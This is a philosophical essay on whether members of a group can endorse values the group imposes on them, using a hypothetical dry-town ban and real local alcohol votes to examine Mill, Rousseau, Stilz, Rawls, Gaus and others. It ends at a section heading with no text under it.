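# Values Imposed by a Group: Whether the Members Who Live Under Them Can Endorse Them

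## What it means for a group to impose values on its members

A group such as a state, town, school or congregation imposes a value when its members must live under an end or standard whether or not they accept it. Most people live under several imposed values, such as a school's idea of good character, a congregation's rules about food, or a state's view of which drugs are too dangerous to sell. People often justify these values by appealing to the members' own good. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether that reason is ever sufficient, and about what it would take for members to accept such a value as their own instead of merely putting up with it.

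Suppose a town has a hundred voters, and they vote sixty to forty to ban alcohol after a campaign arguing that residents would live better sober. From then on, nobody may buy or drink alcohol there. In November 2026, voters in Collingswood, New Jersey, split in almost the same proportion when they voted 3,506 to 2,322 to end a ban on alcohol sales, according to the unofficial count in FOX 5 NY's *NJ borough ends more than a century as a dry town* (2026).

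The forty who lost in the imaginary town can ask whether the majority had the right to bind people who disagree (legitimacy), whether sobriety will make their lives better (benefit), and whether they could ever come to hold sobriety as a value of their own (endorsement). These questions are easy to confuse. If a man who voted against the ban says ten years later that he is glad of it, he is reporting endorsement. His report may be weak evidence of benefit, but it doesn't show that the majority had the right to impose the ban.

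A legitimate rule may not benefit the people who live under it. For more than thirty years it was illegal to import, sell or possess alcohol in Marshall, a small community on the lower Yukon River in Alaska. Its mayor said in 2019 that the ban was not keeping alcohol out, as reported in the Miami Herald's *Alaska community considers switch from alcohol ban to sales*, and residents voted 47 to 32 to allow a store. The mayor's remark doesn't measure how much people drank, but even if the community had every right to pass the ban, it may have gained little from it.

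Nor does benefit supply legitimacy. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism* (1972), discusses a Christian Scientist who refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds. If doctors force it on him he may live for decades, and by the usual measure of health he has gained. Whether anyone had the right to do it is still open. (So, in a way, is the benefit: Dworkin allows that keeping out an "impure" substance may matter more to the man than staying alive.)

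A footnote in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) describes imposed rules that a people came to keep as their own. The Parsees, descendants of Persian fire-worshippers, fled to western India, where Hindu rulers tolerated them on condition that they ate no beef. Later Muslim conquerors added a ban on pork. Neither rule was part of the Parsees' religion, but by Mill's account obedience became "a second nature" and they kept both as a custom. Habit can fall short of endorsement, but even if the Parsees did endorse the rules, that would not show that the rulers had any right to impose them, or that a life without beef and pork was better. Some philosophers accept the endorsement constraint, the thesis that a value cannot improve a person's life unless that person endorses it, but even this thesis makes endorsement only a necessary condition for benefit.

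### Whose good the ban is for

Dworkin's essay gave the standard account of paternalism. He defines it, roughly, as interference with a person's liberty of action that is justified exclusively by that person's own good, including their welfare, happiness, needs, interests and values. His examples include laws that require motorcyclists to wear helmets and laws against swimming at a public beach when no lifeguard is on duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* breaks a later version into three conditions: one person interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, without the other's consent, and only because he believes it will promote the other's good. An interference that fails to help anyone can therefore still be paternalistic.

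A ban on selling alcohol fits this definition slightly awkwardly, because it restrains the seller in order to help the drinker. Dworkin calls such cases impure paternalism. He distinguishes them from ordinary protection of third parties, such as stopping a factory from polluting the air, because the drinker could avoid the harm by not drinking. Mill had already argued that a sales ban wrongs the buyer, not the seller, because the state might just as well forbid a man to drink wine as make it impossible for him to get any.

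A ban that protects other people has a different justification, even if its wording is identical. Mill would not punish anyone simply for being drunk, but he would punish a soldier or policeman for being drunk on duty and put special restrictions on anyone already convicted of violence while drunk. The village council of Kolanur, in the Indian state of Telangana, gave largely this kind of reason when it voted unanimously to ban liquor outlets. The village head said that women and children were suffering most from other people's drinking, according to The New Indian Express' *Kolanur becomes first Telangana village to opt for total liquor prohibition*.

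The two justifications are not always easy to separate. A temperance association of Mill's day claimed that the drink trade violated every citizen's "social rights" by creating disorder and exposing him to dangers. Mill replied that a right so broad would entitle each person to demand that everyone else behave perfectly. His own test was whether conduct causes definite damage, or a definite risk of it, to an individual or the public.

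Some laws look paternalistic but are not, because the people they restrain want the restraint. Dworkin's example is a law that limits the working week to forty hours. Each worker may want shorter hours but be unable to get them alone, since any one worker gains by breaking the rule while the others keep it. The law then enforces the workers' own judgement of their interests instead of overruling it. A ban on alcohol would be of this kind if all hundred residents wanted to be rid of a drinking culture that none of them could escape on their own. If forty residents oppose the ban, this defence applies to at most some of the town.

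### Four ways of living under the ban

The residents of a town that bans alcohol may all behave alike but have different attitudes to the ban. A man who stops drinking because he fears the fine is complying. His neighbour, who thinks the ban is foolish but obeys it without resistance because the vote was fair, is tolerating it. A resident approves of the ban if she judges that the town is right to have it, even if she doesn't enjoy any of it. Dworkin mentions a citizen who believes that a tax increase is necessary to halt inflation but resents the smaller pay cheque each month.

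Endorsing a value here means accepting it as a reason of one's own. A resident who endorses sobriety sees a point in it for her own life, and would still see it if she were in the next town, where the bars are open. She may have voted against the ban if she thinks each person should come to sobriety freely. A person can therefore endorse a value without approving of its imposition, and the reverse is also possible.

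None of the four is consent. The philosopher Kalle Grill (2012) notes in his encyclopedia article *Paternalism* that so-called "subsequent consent" is just a positive attitude towards something that has already happened. If the man is glad of the ban after ten years, that does not mean he agreed to it on polling day.

### Mill and Kant against paternal government

Mill's principle is that society may use power over an adult against his will only to prevent harm to others. His own good, physical or moral, never justifies doing so. Friends and neighbours may argue with him, plead with him or avoid his company, but they may not compel him by law or by the organised pressure of opinion. Mill exempted children and also whole societies he considered "backward". He thought despotism over such societies was legitimate if it improved them.

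Mill denied this power to "any number of persons" as firmly as to one, and that is his most important point for the dry town. Earlier liberals had commonly hoped that a people who governed themselves would need no protection from their own will. Mill replied that those who exercise the power are not always those who are subject to it, so "self-government" means government "of each by all the rest". (The same difference gives rise to Rousseau's problem of how someone who lost the vote could still be obeying only himself.) Mill also argued that the majority is more often right than wrong about how people should treat one another, because voters are then judging their own interests. On how somebody else should live, the majority has only some people's opinion about what is good for other people, which Mill thought was as likely to be wrong as right.

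He did let people bind themselves as a group, but only by mutual agreement and only on matters that concern them jointly and nobody else. A hundred residents could therefore all agree to ban alcohol among themselves, but sixty of them could not make that agreement on behalf of the other forty.

Dworkin found two arguments in Mill, and thought that neither supports a complete prohibition on interfering with people for their own good. The first is that interference usually does more harm than good. This supports at most a presumption against interfering, because compulsion may well be the lesser evil in some cases, such as stopping a man from taking heroin. The second, stronger argument is that choosing for oneself is part of being an autonomous person and has value whatever one chooses. But this leaves room for interference that protects a person's ability to choose later. Mill himself would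 not enforce a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery. By the same reasoning, a town might have a case against drinking that destroys the drinker's capacity to decide anything, though hardly against a glass of wine at dinner.

Dworkin proposed asking which restrictions fully rational people would accept in advance, as insurance against their own weakness and ignorance. He recognized that a dispute about what rational people would accept can really be a dispute about values, so he required the authorities to prove the harm and how likely it is, and to use the least restrictive means that works, even if it costs more. The sixty would have to show that warnings or treatment could not prevent the harm.

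Decades before Mill, Immanuel Kant objected to paternal government in *Theory and Practice* (1793). He held that nobody may force another person to be happy in the way he thinks best for them. A government that decides how its subjects ought to be happy, as a father does for young children, is "the greatest conceivable despotism", however kind the ruler. Unlike Mill's argument about majorities, Kant's objection applies even if the ruler is right about what would make his subjects happy. People disagree about happiness, so no general law can be based on it, and subjects who leave their happiness to a ruler have no rights and depend on his goodwill.

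Yet Kant gave dissenters few grounds for objecting to a law. He considered a law just if a whole people could possibly agree to it, even if they would refuse when asked. By this test, a war tax that falls on everyone in proportion is just even if some taxpayers think the war unnecessary, but not if it spares some landowners and burdens others of the same class. Even if a law will probably make the people less happy, they "can do nothing but obey". Kant expected the same obedience from women and servants, whom he denied the vote. It is unclear whether the dry town's ban passes his test. A whole people could conceivably agree to give up alcohol, so it might, even though Kant rules out making one's neighbours happy as a ground for legislation.

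### When the paternalist is a crowd

The usual definitions of paternalism and Mill's principle both depend on the reason for an interference. One person's reasons can be mixed, but Grill (2018) argues in *Paternalism by and towards Groups* that the problem is worse for groups, whose members may back the same measure for different reasons. It may then be unclear whether the measure is paternalistic at all, which he calls the diversity problem.

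Suppose that of the sixty people who voted for the ban, twenty-five want to save drinkers from themselves, twenty want to protect drinkers' families, ten think drinking is sinful whether or not it hurts anyone, and five want to keep a particular shop out of town. If a law is paternalistic only when benevolence towards the people it restrains is the sole reason behind it, one voter with another motive is enough to make the ban non-paternalistic. If any trace of such benevolence suffices, one benevolent voter makes it paternalistic. If the main reason decides, we need a way to identify the main reason of sixty people. The twenty-five are the largest bloc but not a majority, and the twenty may care far more. Grill does not consider these problems insoluble, but thinks nobody has done the work needed to solve them.

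Real electorates are at least this mixed. Double Oak, Texas, voted 1,020 to 814 against allowing alcohol sales in November 2026, according to Cross Timbers Gazette's *Election Results* (2026). In a letter, Cross Timbers Gazette's *Proposed Double Oak development deserves more scrutiny* (2026), a resident who had urged a "no" vote wrote that he and his neighbours had nothing against alcohol sales but opposed a planned shopping centre and its traffic. Carrico (2026), a former mayor who argued for a "yes" vote in *Double Oak deserves facts, not fear*, insisted that the shopping centre was a separate decision and based his case mainly on town revenue. Neither man based his argument on whether drinking is good for the drinker.

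A law can stay in force while its supporters' reasons change, a point Grill credits to the legal philosopher Douglas Husak. Collingswood's ban on alcohol sales goes back to an 1873 vote, which El Diario NY's *Collingswood elimina una prohibición de 138 años y permitirá vender alcohol* (2026) connects with the religious and social traditions of the period, so recent residents lived under a purpose that none of them had chosen. PhillyVoice's *Collingswood weighs dropping dry town status to allow liquor sales at restaurants* (2026) reported that by 2026 a leading argument for lifting the ban was the income from licences. Courts can also replace the reason for a law. Dworkin cites a Rhode Island ruling that upheld a helmet law on the ground that injured riders might become a public expense, whatever the legislators had originally intended.

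Husak's remedy was to judge a law by its best rationale. Grill objects that a convinced anti-paternalist, who thinks that benevolence is never a good reason for interference, would then have to say that no law is paternalistic. He proposes that we stop calling actions and laws paternalistic and apply the word to a reason combined with an interference, when a person's own good is treated as a reason for interfering with him against his will. In the dry town, the motive of the twenty-five is paternalistic towards each unwilling drinker, the motive of the twenty is not, and the ban itself is neither paternalistic nor non-paternalistic. This fits Mill rather well, since his principle rejects a kind of justification rather than a kind of law. The drawback is that the question "is this paternalism?" no longer has a short answer.

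Several philosophers in the 1980s, including Dworkin, preferred to apply the term "paternalistic" to actions and let the majority's consent decide whether it fit. On their view, a measure that restrains and benefits everyone is not paternalistic if most people consent to it and its purpose is to benefit those who consent, though it may be unfair to the rest. Grill finds the fifty per cent line arbitrary and also asks why the majority consents. Suppose sixty per cent of a group vote to ban alcohol. If they are drinkers who want help keeping their own resolutions, the other forty per cent are bystanders who lose some freedom for the sake of other people. But if the majority never drink and vote for the ban because they think the minority are ruining their own lives, they are using their consent to paternalise the minority. It seems very odd to call that ban non-paternalistic because its supporters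 outnumber its opponents.

Grill's account also lets an opponent of paternalism assess the ban without deciding whether the law as a whole is paternalistic. She can set aside every reason that appeals to the good of the unwilling drinkers and ask whether the remaining reasons, such as the safety of families or the wishes of residents who want the restriction for themselves, justify what the forty lose.

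## Philosophical arguments on whether a group's decision can be a member's own

Even if the sixty who voted for the ban had good reasons and every right to pass it, the forty who lost may still feel that other people made the decision for them. One reply is that the town decided, and the forty are as much a part of the town as anyone else. Philosophers have tried in several ways to turn this reply into an argument.

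A group's decision can be a member's own because she helped to make it or because she accepts it, and one can be true without the other. A resident who was abroad when her town voted for a ban may be delighted with it although she had no part in the decision, while a man who voted for it to please his wife may regret it within days. People arguing about self-government often switch from one sense to the other.

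### One shared will

The problem goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who in *The Social Contract* (1762) looked for a form of association in which each member "may still obey himself alone, and remain as free as before". In his solution, each person first gives himself and all his rights to the community. Because everyone does this on the same terms, nobody gains by making them harsh, and each person acquires over every other member the same right he gives up. Together they form one public body with a will of its own, the general will.

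Rousseau distinguished the general will, which aims at the common interest, from the will of all, which is the sum of what people privately want. If most of a town's residents vote for a ban because each expects to gain from it (a quieter street, a rival's shop closed), the result expresses only the will of all. To find the general will, they have to vote on whether the ban would be good for the town. A person's private will can also conflict with his will as a citizen. For example, a taxpayer may want everyone to pay for the roads but hope to avoid paying himself.

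Rousseau requires unanimity only for the original contract, and anyone who refuses to join remains a foreigner among citizens. Once the state exists, living there counts as consent, and the majority binds the rest. In the chapter *Voting* he asks how the outvoted can be free under laws they opposed. He answers that citizens vote on whether a proposal agrees with the general will, which is already the will of each of them, rather than on whether they like it. An outvoted citizen therefore learns that he "was mistaken" about the general will. If his side had won, he would have got the opposite of what he willed, and Rousseau thinks he would then have been unfree.

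This argument is more plausible than it sounds, but only when the members share a goal. If a group of walkers all want to reach the same village and only the right-hand path leads there, a walker who votes for the left-hand path gets what he wants by losing the vote. But some of the forty may want to live in a town where people can have a beer after work. They haven't made a mistake about how to reach the majority's goal, because they don't share it.

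Rousseau saw part of this difficulty. His argument assumes that the majority still has the qualities of the general will, and he says that when it doesn't, nobody is free, whichever side he takes. He didn't trust unanimity in itself either, because frightened people also vote alike. He recalls Roman senators who cursed Vitellius, a rival of the reigning emperor, while making a deafening noise, so that if Vitellius came to power he couldn't know what each of them had said. Rousseau advised that the more serious the question, the closer the vote should come to unanimity. By that rule, sixty votes in a hundred seems a small majority for a decision about how everyone may live.

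Rousseau's notorious phrase "forced to be free" comes from a passage about people who want the rights of a citizen without the duties. He says that the whole body of citizens will compel anyone who refuses to obey the general will, and that this frees him because it protects him from depending on any particular person. The argument has some merit, since a tenant who must obey the same law as his landlord is in some ways freer than one who must obey the landlord. But it doesn't show that every law the majority passes expresses the will of the person it restrains.

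Even when everyone votes according to their view of the common good, losing is at most evidence that a voter was mistaken. Condorcet's jury theorem gives conditions under which a majority is more reliable than a single voter, and a man who opposed the town's alcohol ban might sensibly change his mind if he knows those conditions hold. He would then accept the ban, but that wouldn't mean he had wanted it all along. If he isn't persuaded, he faces what the philosopher Richard Wollheim called a paradox of democracy: he believes that the town should not ban alcohol and also, as a democrat, that it should.

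In *The Philosophical Theory of the State* (1899), the British philosopher Bernard Bosanquet gave a reason to say that such a man wills the law anyway. According to the encyclopedia article *Bosanquet, Bernard*, he distinguished a person's "actual" will, which is what he wants at the moment, from his "real" will, which is what would wholly satisfy him. A drinker wants another whisky, but he also wants to keep his job and to be sober when his daughter visits. Bosanquet thought that to find out what the drinker really wills, we have to correct each of his wants in light of the others, then harmonise the result with what other people want. On this view, the state is morally justified because its laws reinforce this real will.

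In his lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), Isaiah Berlin allowed that it may sometimes be right to coerce people for the sake of a goal they would pursue themselves if they were wiser. But he rejected the further claim that this isn't coercion, because their real selves have willed it. He called it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what a man would choose if he were somebody he is not, or not yet, with what he actually chooses. A ruler who accepts this claim can ignore what people say they want and still say he is setting them free.

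Bosanquet's defenders can reply that the real will need not belong to an imaginary person, since many drinkers say when sober that they care more about their job than about whisky. But the evidence for what these drinkers want is what they say, and nobody needs a theory of the real will to believe them. The theory makes a difference when a man has thought about it and prefers the pub, and there Berlin's objection seems right. Bosanquet's last step is especially dangerous, because harmonising a man's wants with his neighbours' could leave him "willing" almost anything they want. Rousseau is less open to this objection because his citizens actually vote, although he too tells the losing voter what his will was, whatever the voter says.

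Robert Paul Wolff's *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970) argues that an autonomous person must decide for himself what he ought to do. He may follow a law because he thinks it right or because breaking it would cause harm, but never just because an authority commands it. Wolff found only one arrangement that reconciles authority with autonomy, direct democracy by unanimous vote, because each member then obeys a law he has willed himself. Under majority rule, the minority submits to the majority. Wolff agreed that if members promise beforehand to accept the result, the promise binds them, but he thought they gave up their autonomy by making it.

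A unanimity rule would have kept Collingswood dry in 2026 against the wishes of most of its voters. Critics also say that Wolff asks too much of an autonomous person. A woman who promises to meet a friend at six is no longer free to decide at half past five whether to go, yet hardly anyone would say she has stopped running her own life. An agreement to accept the result of a vote may likewise leave a person's autonomy intact. This reply seems correct, but it applies only to people who made such an agreement. It also explains why a loser should go along with the ban but does not make the ban her choice.

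### Joint authorship

Wolff recognised only my will and other people's, but Lovett and Zuehl, in *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, describe a will that is mine because I share it with others. They follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating autonomy as authorship of one's own life. An author must help to cause what he is the author of, so approving of it isn't enough. If a lottery assigned you a spouse and you turned out to be happy, you would have a good marriage that you had not chosen.

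Niko Kolodny and several other philosophers object that voters don't stand in this relation to laws. Whom I marry is up to me, but the result of an election isn't up to any single voter. Part of the objection is that a single vote rarely causes the result, since almost every election would have ended the same way without it. Lovett and Zuehl reply that a thing can contribute to a result without being necessary for it. All sixty votes helped to pass the ban, although fifty-one would have been enough. The other part of the objection is that voters lack control, and Lovett and Zuehl concede much of this. They accept that being the sole author of something requires control over it, and that the citizens of a state can't all have individual control over the same law.

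People can also do things together, however. Two housemates may decide to paint their house blue, though neither has any wish to paint it alone, and the colour then expresses an intention they share. Adapting an account by the philosopher Michael Bratman, Lovett and Zuehl say that people have a joint intention when three conditions hold:

- Each of them aims at the group's doing the thing.
- Each has a plan for contributing to it, and the plans are compatible. One housemate will paint the front and back, the other the sides.
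- Most of them are disposed to do their part just in case they think enough others will do theirs for it to help.

When the attitudes that make up a shared intention bring about a result in the normal way, everyone who shares the intention is a joint author of the result. In a jazz quartet, the clarinettist changes tempo when the drummer does, and all four players may be authors of the song although none of them controls it. Philosophers usually add that the participants must know about one another's attitudes. Lovett and Zuehl think full common knowledge is too much to require of a large group, and leave open what weaker condition should replace it.

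Their political example is the creation of Social Security, the American public pension system. Suppose that by 1932 many Democrats wanted to bring it about together and planned to vote for Franklin Roosevelt for that reason, provided they thought enough others would too. If their votes then led to the law of 1935, these Democrats are its joint authors, even though there were millions of them. A joint intention can have an enormous effect on policy, and sharing it widely makes it stronger. On this view, authorship depends on the influence of the shared intention, and each person's contribution can be any size above zero.

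Lovett and Zuehl ask why, if a small share in a joint decision is enough for authorship, everybody shouldn't vote on whom you marry. They answer that you would often lose, and then you would not be an author of the decision. Even if you won, your authorship would be fragile, because the others would have outvoted you if you had wanted someone else. People want authorship of their personal lives that survives a change of mind. Sobriety seems closer to marriage than to Social Security in this respect. A resident who votes for the ban in November but would like a glass of champagne at her sister's wedding in June has exchanged a choice she controlled for one she shares with ninety-nine other people. On this theory she is an author of the ban, but her loss of control is also a reason against having it.

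#### Whether "the town" could be the author

Lovett and Zuehl reject the argument that the town's residents are self-governing because the town is itself an agent that decided to go dry. Rousseau's public body with a single will suggests something like this argument. If the group has a will distinct from its members' wills, it is hard to see how the group's autonomy serves any member's interest in being autonomous. The forty could accept that the town got what it wanted and still complain that they didn't. Joint intentions avoid this problem because they consist of individual people's attitudes, although nobody could have such an intention alone.

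Lovett and Zuehl argue that being an author of the laws matters even when the laws would be good without one's involvement. They imagine that a reliable deity creates an algorithm that takes in a description of current social conditions and produces perfectly just laws. They grant that a society as unjust as ours would have strong reasons to replace its legislature with this algorithm, but they think something of value would be lost. Inequality of power can't explain the loss, since everyone would be equally powerless. Coercion by the lawmaker can't explain it either if coercion is a relation between agents, since an algorithm isn't an agent. They conclude that the citizens would lose their joint authorship of the laws.

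The case separates good laws from laws of one's own about as clearly as an imaginary case can, but its weakness is that it depends on the reader's sense of loss. Lovett and Zuehl mention that some philosophers find the example too fantastic to judge, and compare it to a more familiar one, a constitution that long-dead people wrote and that living voters can hardly change. Kolodny accepts that nobody stands in a bad power relation to the dead. He thinks that if rigid constitutions are a problem, it is because of their effects. The example offers no further argument to someone who agrees with him and would switch to the algorithm without feeling any loss. Those who do feel a loss might also feel it for other reasons. For instance, they may value arguing about laws, whether or not the laws express anything they intended.

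#### Whether a voter who lost is an author

Lovett and Zuehl say that the decision that went against her is not her own, since none of the forty aimed at the ban or did anything to bring it about. They think that political losers have less self-government than winners, and that a deeply divided society can achieve less of it than one that agrees.

Lovett and Zuehl offer the losers of a vote some consolations. Those who lose today have often won before, and most of the laws people live under are left over from earlier decisions. Losers may also be authors of a policy's general character. British voters who disagree about whether to spend £190 billion or £200 billion on the National Health Service may share the intention that it should exist. People who agree that the majority should decide can also be authors of the fact that it did, which may explain why they feel less alienated from decisions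 they opposed. Lovett and Zuehl add that this doesn't make them authors of the decisions themselves.

How far this applies to the forty depends on what else they share with the sixty. An argument about a health budget takes place within a wider agreement, but an argument about whether the town should be dry may not. If the forty object to the town having any policy on how adults spend their evenings, they share no general policy of that kind with the sixty. They might still be authors of the town's schools, roads and voting rules. A minority that loses on nearly everything, year after year, doesn't have even that. Lovett and Zuehl accept that such minorities share relatively little in the value of self-government, and they see this as a reason to make decisions in smaller communities and to draw boundaries around people who tend to agree. That would help only if those people live in the same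 place.

The winners have a problem too. All sixty may have intended the ban, and so may have authored it together, but only twenty-five of them wanted to save drinkers from themselves. It doesn't follow that all sixty authored that value. A group can jointly author a rule without authoring the idea of a good life that the rule's defenders later read into it.

Authorship also requires that people's aims be authentic, so agreement produced by manipulation doesn't count. Lovett (2020) worries in *Democratic Autonomy and the Shortcomings of Citizens* that ordinary politics often falls short of this. He cites work by the political scientist Gabriel Lenz on surveys that interviewed the same voters repeatedly. Before the American presidential debates of 2000, about 70 per cent of the public supported letting people invest their Social Security contributions in the stock market. After Al Gore opposed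 the idea in a debate, almost all of his strongest supporters who learned of his position adopted it, and supporters of George W. Bush who had been against the idea became much more likely to favour it. Lenz found clear evidence of the same pattern in seven of nine further cases. If the sixty voted for the ban because a leader they liked told them to, it is less clear that the ban expresses their own intention. Some deference is surely harmless, though, since a voter who trusts the local doctor's opinion about drink has judged for herself that the doctor is worth trusting.

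Lovett and Zuehl's account is also strict in rejecting lawmaking by a randomly chosen assembly, even if its members would study the issues carefully and pass the laws that everyone else would support if better informed. They say a law doesn't express people's will merely because those people would have supported it. This puts them on Berlin's side against Bosanquet. It also means they can't tell the losers of a vote that the result expresses their will because they would have supported it if better informed.

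### Cooperation that the members affirm

Perhaps a member can regard a group's decisions as her own without being on the winning side. Anna Stilz suggests how in *Decolonization and Self-Determination* (2015), an essay on the wrong of colonial rule. She argues that people have an interest in good government as "takers" of what it provides, and a separate interest as "makers" of the institutions they live under. A colonial regime that protected everyone's basic rights could satisfy the first interest without satisfying the second. She thinks most people would still object to it.

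The lack of a vote doesn't seem to fully explain what was wrong with colonial rule. Stilz imagines that in 2011, instead of supporting the Libyan uprising against Muammar Qaddafi, France overthrows him, annexes the country, governs it justly and gives Libyans the same democratic rights as other French citizens. Each Libyan's vote would count for very little, but that is true in any large country, so it hardly explains why the annexation still seems wrong. A right to vote doesn't settle which group a person should vote in. A referendum in France and Libya combined wouldn't help, since the French could carry it on their own.

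Ireland was a real case of this kind. It elected members to the British Parliament from 1801 until 1922, and many Irish people still regarded British rule as alien. Stilz thinks this alienation is what mattered. In her view, a state exists through the cooperation of its members, who obey the law, pay taxes, vote and help officials, each understanding this as a part in something they do together. Their wills are present in the state when two conditions hold. The first is minimal justice, which means that their cooperation protects basic rights, including personal security, subsistence and the freedom to form and express political opinions, and so is reasonable to value. The second is that citizens generally do affirm their cooperation. Affirmation out of fear or indoctrination doesn't count, which is one reason she insists on the basic rights.

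She compares this to her university department, where she often disagrees with her colleagues about whom to hire. She still prefers that they decide together, and would feel disrespected if the dean overruled them, even to hire the candidate she wanted. One of the forty might likewise think the ban is silly but see it as his town's own decision, and be furious if the state government abolished it. This attitude is real and common, and Lovett and Zuehl's theory has trouble with it. But he is affirming the town and its way of deciding, which he can do all his life without seeing any point in sobriety.

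Other people don't feel this way about any state. Stilz quotes a remark attributed to Albert Einstein that his allegiance to a government was a business matter, like his relation to a life insurance company. Such a person would not mind if an equally just state annexed his own. She contrasts him with a citizen of Brazil who values Brazilian law as something he and his compatriots have made, and who would care very much if Argentina took over, however good its courts were. Stilz recognises that how many people resemble the Brazilian is an empirical question. She expects that most would protest against even a benevolent annexation, but admits that the objection to a reformed empire is much weaker if most people are like Einstein.

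Her account requires only a wide majority to affirm the state. The remaining anarchists or socialists have no claim against it, partly because each person has a duty of justice that he can fulfil only by taking part in some reasonably just state. This may well be right about legitimacy, but it means that the group's decisions bind the lone dissenter because other people regard those decisions as their own.

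#### What the Hawaii vote can show

Stilz uses Hawaii to show that people can come to affirm a political union that began by force. American plantation owners overthrew the Hawaiian monarchy in 1893, and the United States annexed the islands five years later. She writes that, over time, racial discrimination lessened and the planters lost their political power. She reports that 93 per cent voted for statehood in a 1954 referendum, and concludes that any reason to restore independence had lapsed.

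The date is wrong. The vote took place on June 27, 1959, according to President Eisenhower's *Proclamation 3309* (1959). Her percentage is about right. The website Statehood Hawaii lists 132,773 votes in favour and 7,971 against, which is 94 per cent in favour. Turnout is in dispute. The historian Roger Bell, quoted on the site, put it at almost 90 per cent of eligible voters, but the site's own rough estimate from census figures is that most people old enough to vote did not vote yes.

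A more serious difficulty is the choice on the ballot, which asked whether Hawaii should immediately be admitted to the Union as a state. As EBSCO's *Hawaii statehood* notes, Hawaiian sovereignty activists later objected that voters could choose only between statehood and, by implication, remaining a territory. They could not vote for independence or for free association with the United States. Someone who most wanted independence might sensibly have voted yes, since a state at least elects its own governor and has votes in Congress.

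The vote also counted all resident voters together. In Public Law 103-150 (1993), its apology for the overthrow, the U.S. Congress acknowledged that Native Hawaiians had never directly given up their claims to sovereignty "through a plebiscite or referendum". Stilz herself argues that a joint referendum of the French and the Libyans can't show that the Libyans accept annexation. By the same reasoning, a joint vote of Native Hawaiians and everyone who had settled in Hawaii since the overthrow can't show that Native Hawaiians accepted theirs. The result is good evidence that Hawaii's voters preferred statehood to being a territory, but weak evidence that Native Hawaiians had come to see the union as their own.

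#### Miller's objection, and minorities with nowhere to go

Stilz thinks that alienation can give a group a claim to redraw boundaries even when its government is now just. She compares some colonised peoples to a woman whose husband used to be an alcoholic. Even if he is now sober, loving and sincerely sorry, she may still reasonably want to leave. Stilz also thinks that groups without such a history can have weaker claims, and mentions Scotland and Quebec.

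In *Neo-Kantian Theories of Self-Determination*, David Miller objects that Stilz's theory makes secession too easy. Stilz begins from Kant's idea that people who live side by side must submit to a common legal order whether they like it or not. Miller argues that if a group may leave when it stops affirming that order, the theory has become one based on consent, and any disaffected district could break away. Stilz replies that only groups with a territory and representative practices have such claims, that these groups must be able to sustain a just government, and that other people's interests can outweigh the claims. Miller answers that philosophers who openly base the state on consent impose much the same conditions.

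He also doubts that distinct political priorities explain the cases Stilz has in mind. Surveys have found that Scottish political values differ very little from those of large parts of England. He thinks the Irish before 1922 shared an explicitly anti-British identity, and that cultural identity of this sort is what makes people see a government's acts as theirs. That may be good political sociology, but Miller acknowledges that a national identity tends to have a core and a margin, and that recent immigrants and cultural minorities may be named as co-authors of policies they deeply oppose. *Unwanted Compatriots* (2021) raises a related difficulty for the later version of Stilz's theory. That version gives heavy weight to a group's unwillingness to share institutions with others when the group wants to secede, but almost none to people's unwillingness to share them with newcomers, which Stilz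 treats as irrational or immoral.

Minorities that always lose show the limits of Stilz's view. She concedes that some groups are so intensely and persistently alienated that their citizenship has lost its value for them, though she does not think ordinary disagreement makes anyone an outsider. On her theory, the forty might claim a district of their own, where they could open a bar, if they all lived at the north end of town. They would have no such claim if they lived scattered among the sixty, even though the ban might feel just as foreign to them. Where they live may determine what anyone can do about their situation, but it is hard to believe that it determines whether the town's values are their own.

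### Reasons that each person could accept

Defenders of public justification ask whether each person who must obey a rule has sufficient reason, from their own point of view, to accept it. They don't require the losers to share a will with the winners. John Rawls gave the best-known version in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He assumed that free people will always disagree about religion and the good life, and that much of this disagreement is reasonable. He argued that citizens may legitimately use their political power over one another only under a constitution whose essentials all of them can reasonably be expected to endorse. They should therefore defend their votes on such fundamental matters with political values that others can share, such as equal liberty and public safety, and not with doctrines that only some believe.

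The ten residents who think drinking is sinful could not justify a basic law to the others on that ground, but the twenty who want to protect families could justify one on theirs if the danger is real. Rawls applied this demand chiefly to constitutional essentials and questions of basic justice, so it is debatable whether it covers a local ban on alcohol.

Gerald Gaus, in *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), dropped the requirement that the reasons be shared. One person may accept a rule because of her faith and another because of his insurance premiums, as long as each has sufficient reason of their own to prefer the rule to having no binding rule on the subject. This lets the ten count their religious reason in favour of the ban, but it also gives every member of the public something like a veto. If even a few of the forty, reasoning from their own values, would rather have no rule about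 alcohol than this one, the ban fails. Gaus's approach therefore favours liberty where people's ideals conflict. It comes closer than any of the other theories to Wolff's demand for unanimity, although it requires that everyone have sufficient reason to accept a rule, not that everyone vote for it.

People sometimes reject a rule out of spite or because they have misread it, and it would be odd to let that settle whether the rule is justified. So rather than simply ask people whether they agree, Rawls considered what reasonable citizens could endorse. Reasonable citizens, roughly, are willing to cooperate on fair terms and accept that others may disagree with them in good faith. Gaus considered what a person would conclude after a respectable amount of good reasoning. Berlin's objection applies here too, because when a man says no, the philosopher replies that an improved version of him would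 say yes. Kant's and Dworkin's tests of hypothetical agreement are open to the same suspicion.

One reply is that public justification is a theory of when coercion is permissible, so its defenders need not claim that the coercion is freedom. They can tell the dissenter that he was outvoted and that the town is now forcing him, but that he still has reason to accept the rule. Berlin objected to denying the coercion, but not to all coercion. This reply works, but it makes public justification an account of legitimacy and leaves open whether the decision is in any sense the dissenter's own.

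Gaus can add that his idealisation is modest. Suppose a man opposes the ban because he wrongly believes that his heart medicine is safe with alcohol, and he would be horrified to learn the truth. Correcting that belief wouldn't change his values, and he would probably recognise the conclusion as his own once somebody had explained it. Suppose instead that he knows the exact risks and thinks that evenings with his friends at the bar are worth a few years of life. We could get his agreement only by giving him different values, and then the agreement would not be his own.

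Most real disputes about imposed values fall between these cases, because people's beliefs about a good life mix facts with values. If a theorist corrects very little in the residents' beliefs, some resident will have a reason to reject almost any such rule. Correcting a great deal makes it possible to justify far more rules, but for reasons the residents may not recognise. Rawls's use of the word "reasonable" raises a similar difficulty, since a citizen who rejects the basic terms of cooperation loses his power to block them, and somebody has to decide who counts as such a citizen. A practical check is to explain the facts to the dissenter, answer his questions, and see whether he accepts the argument. If he still refuses, the town may have a case for overruling him, but it shouldn't claim that he agreed.

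## Philosophical arguments on whether unendorsed values can improve a life

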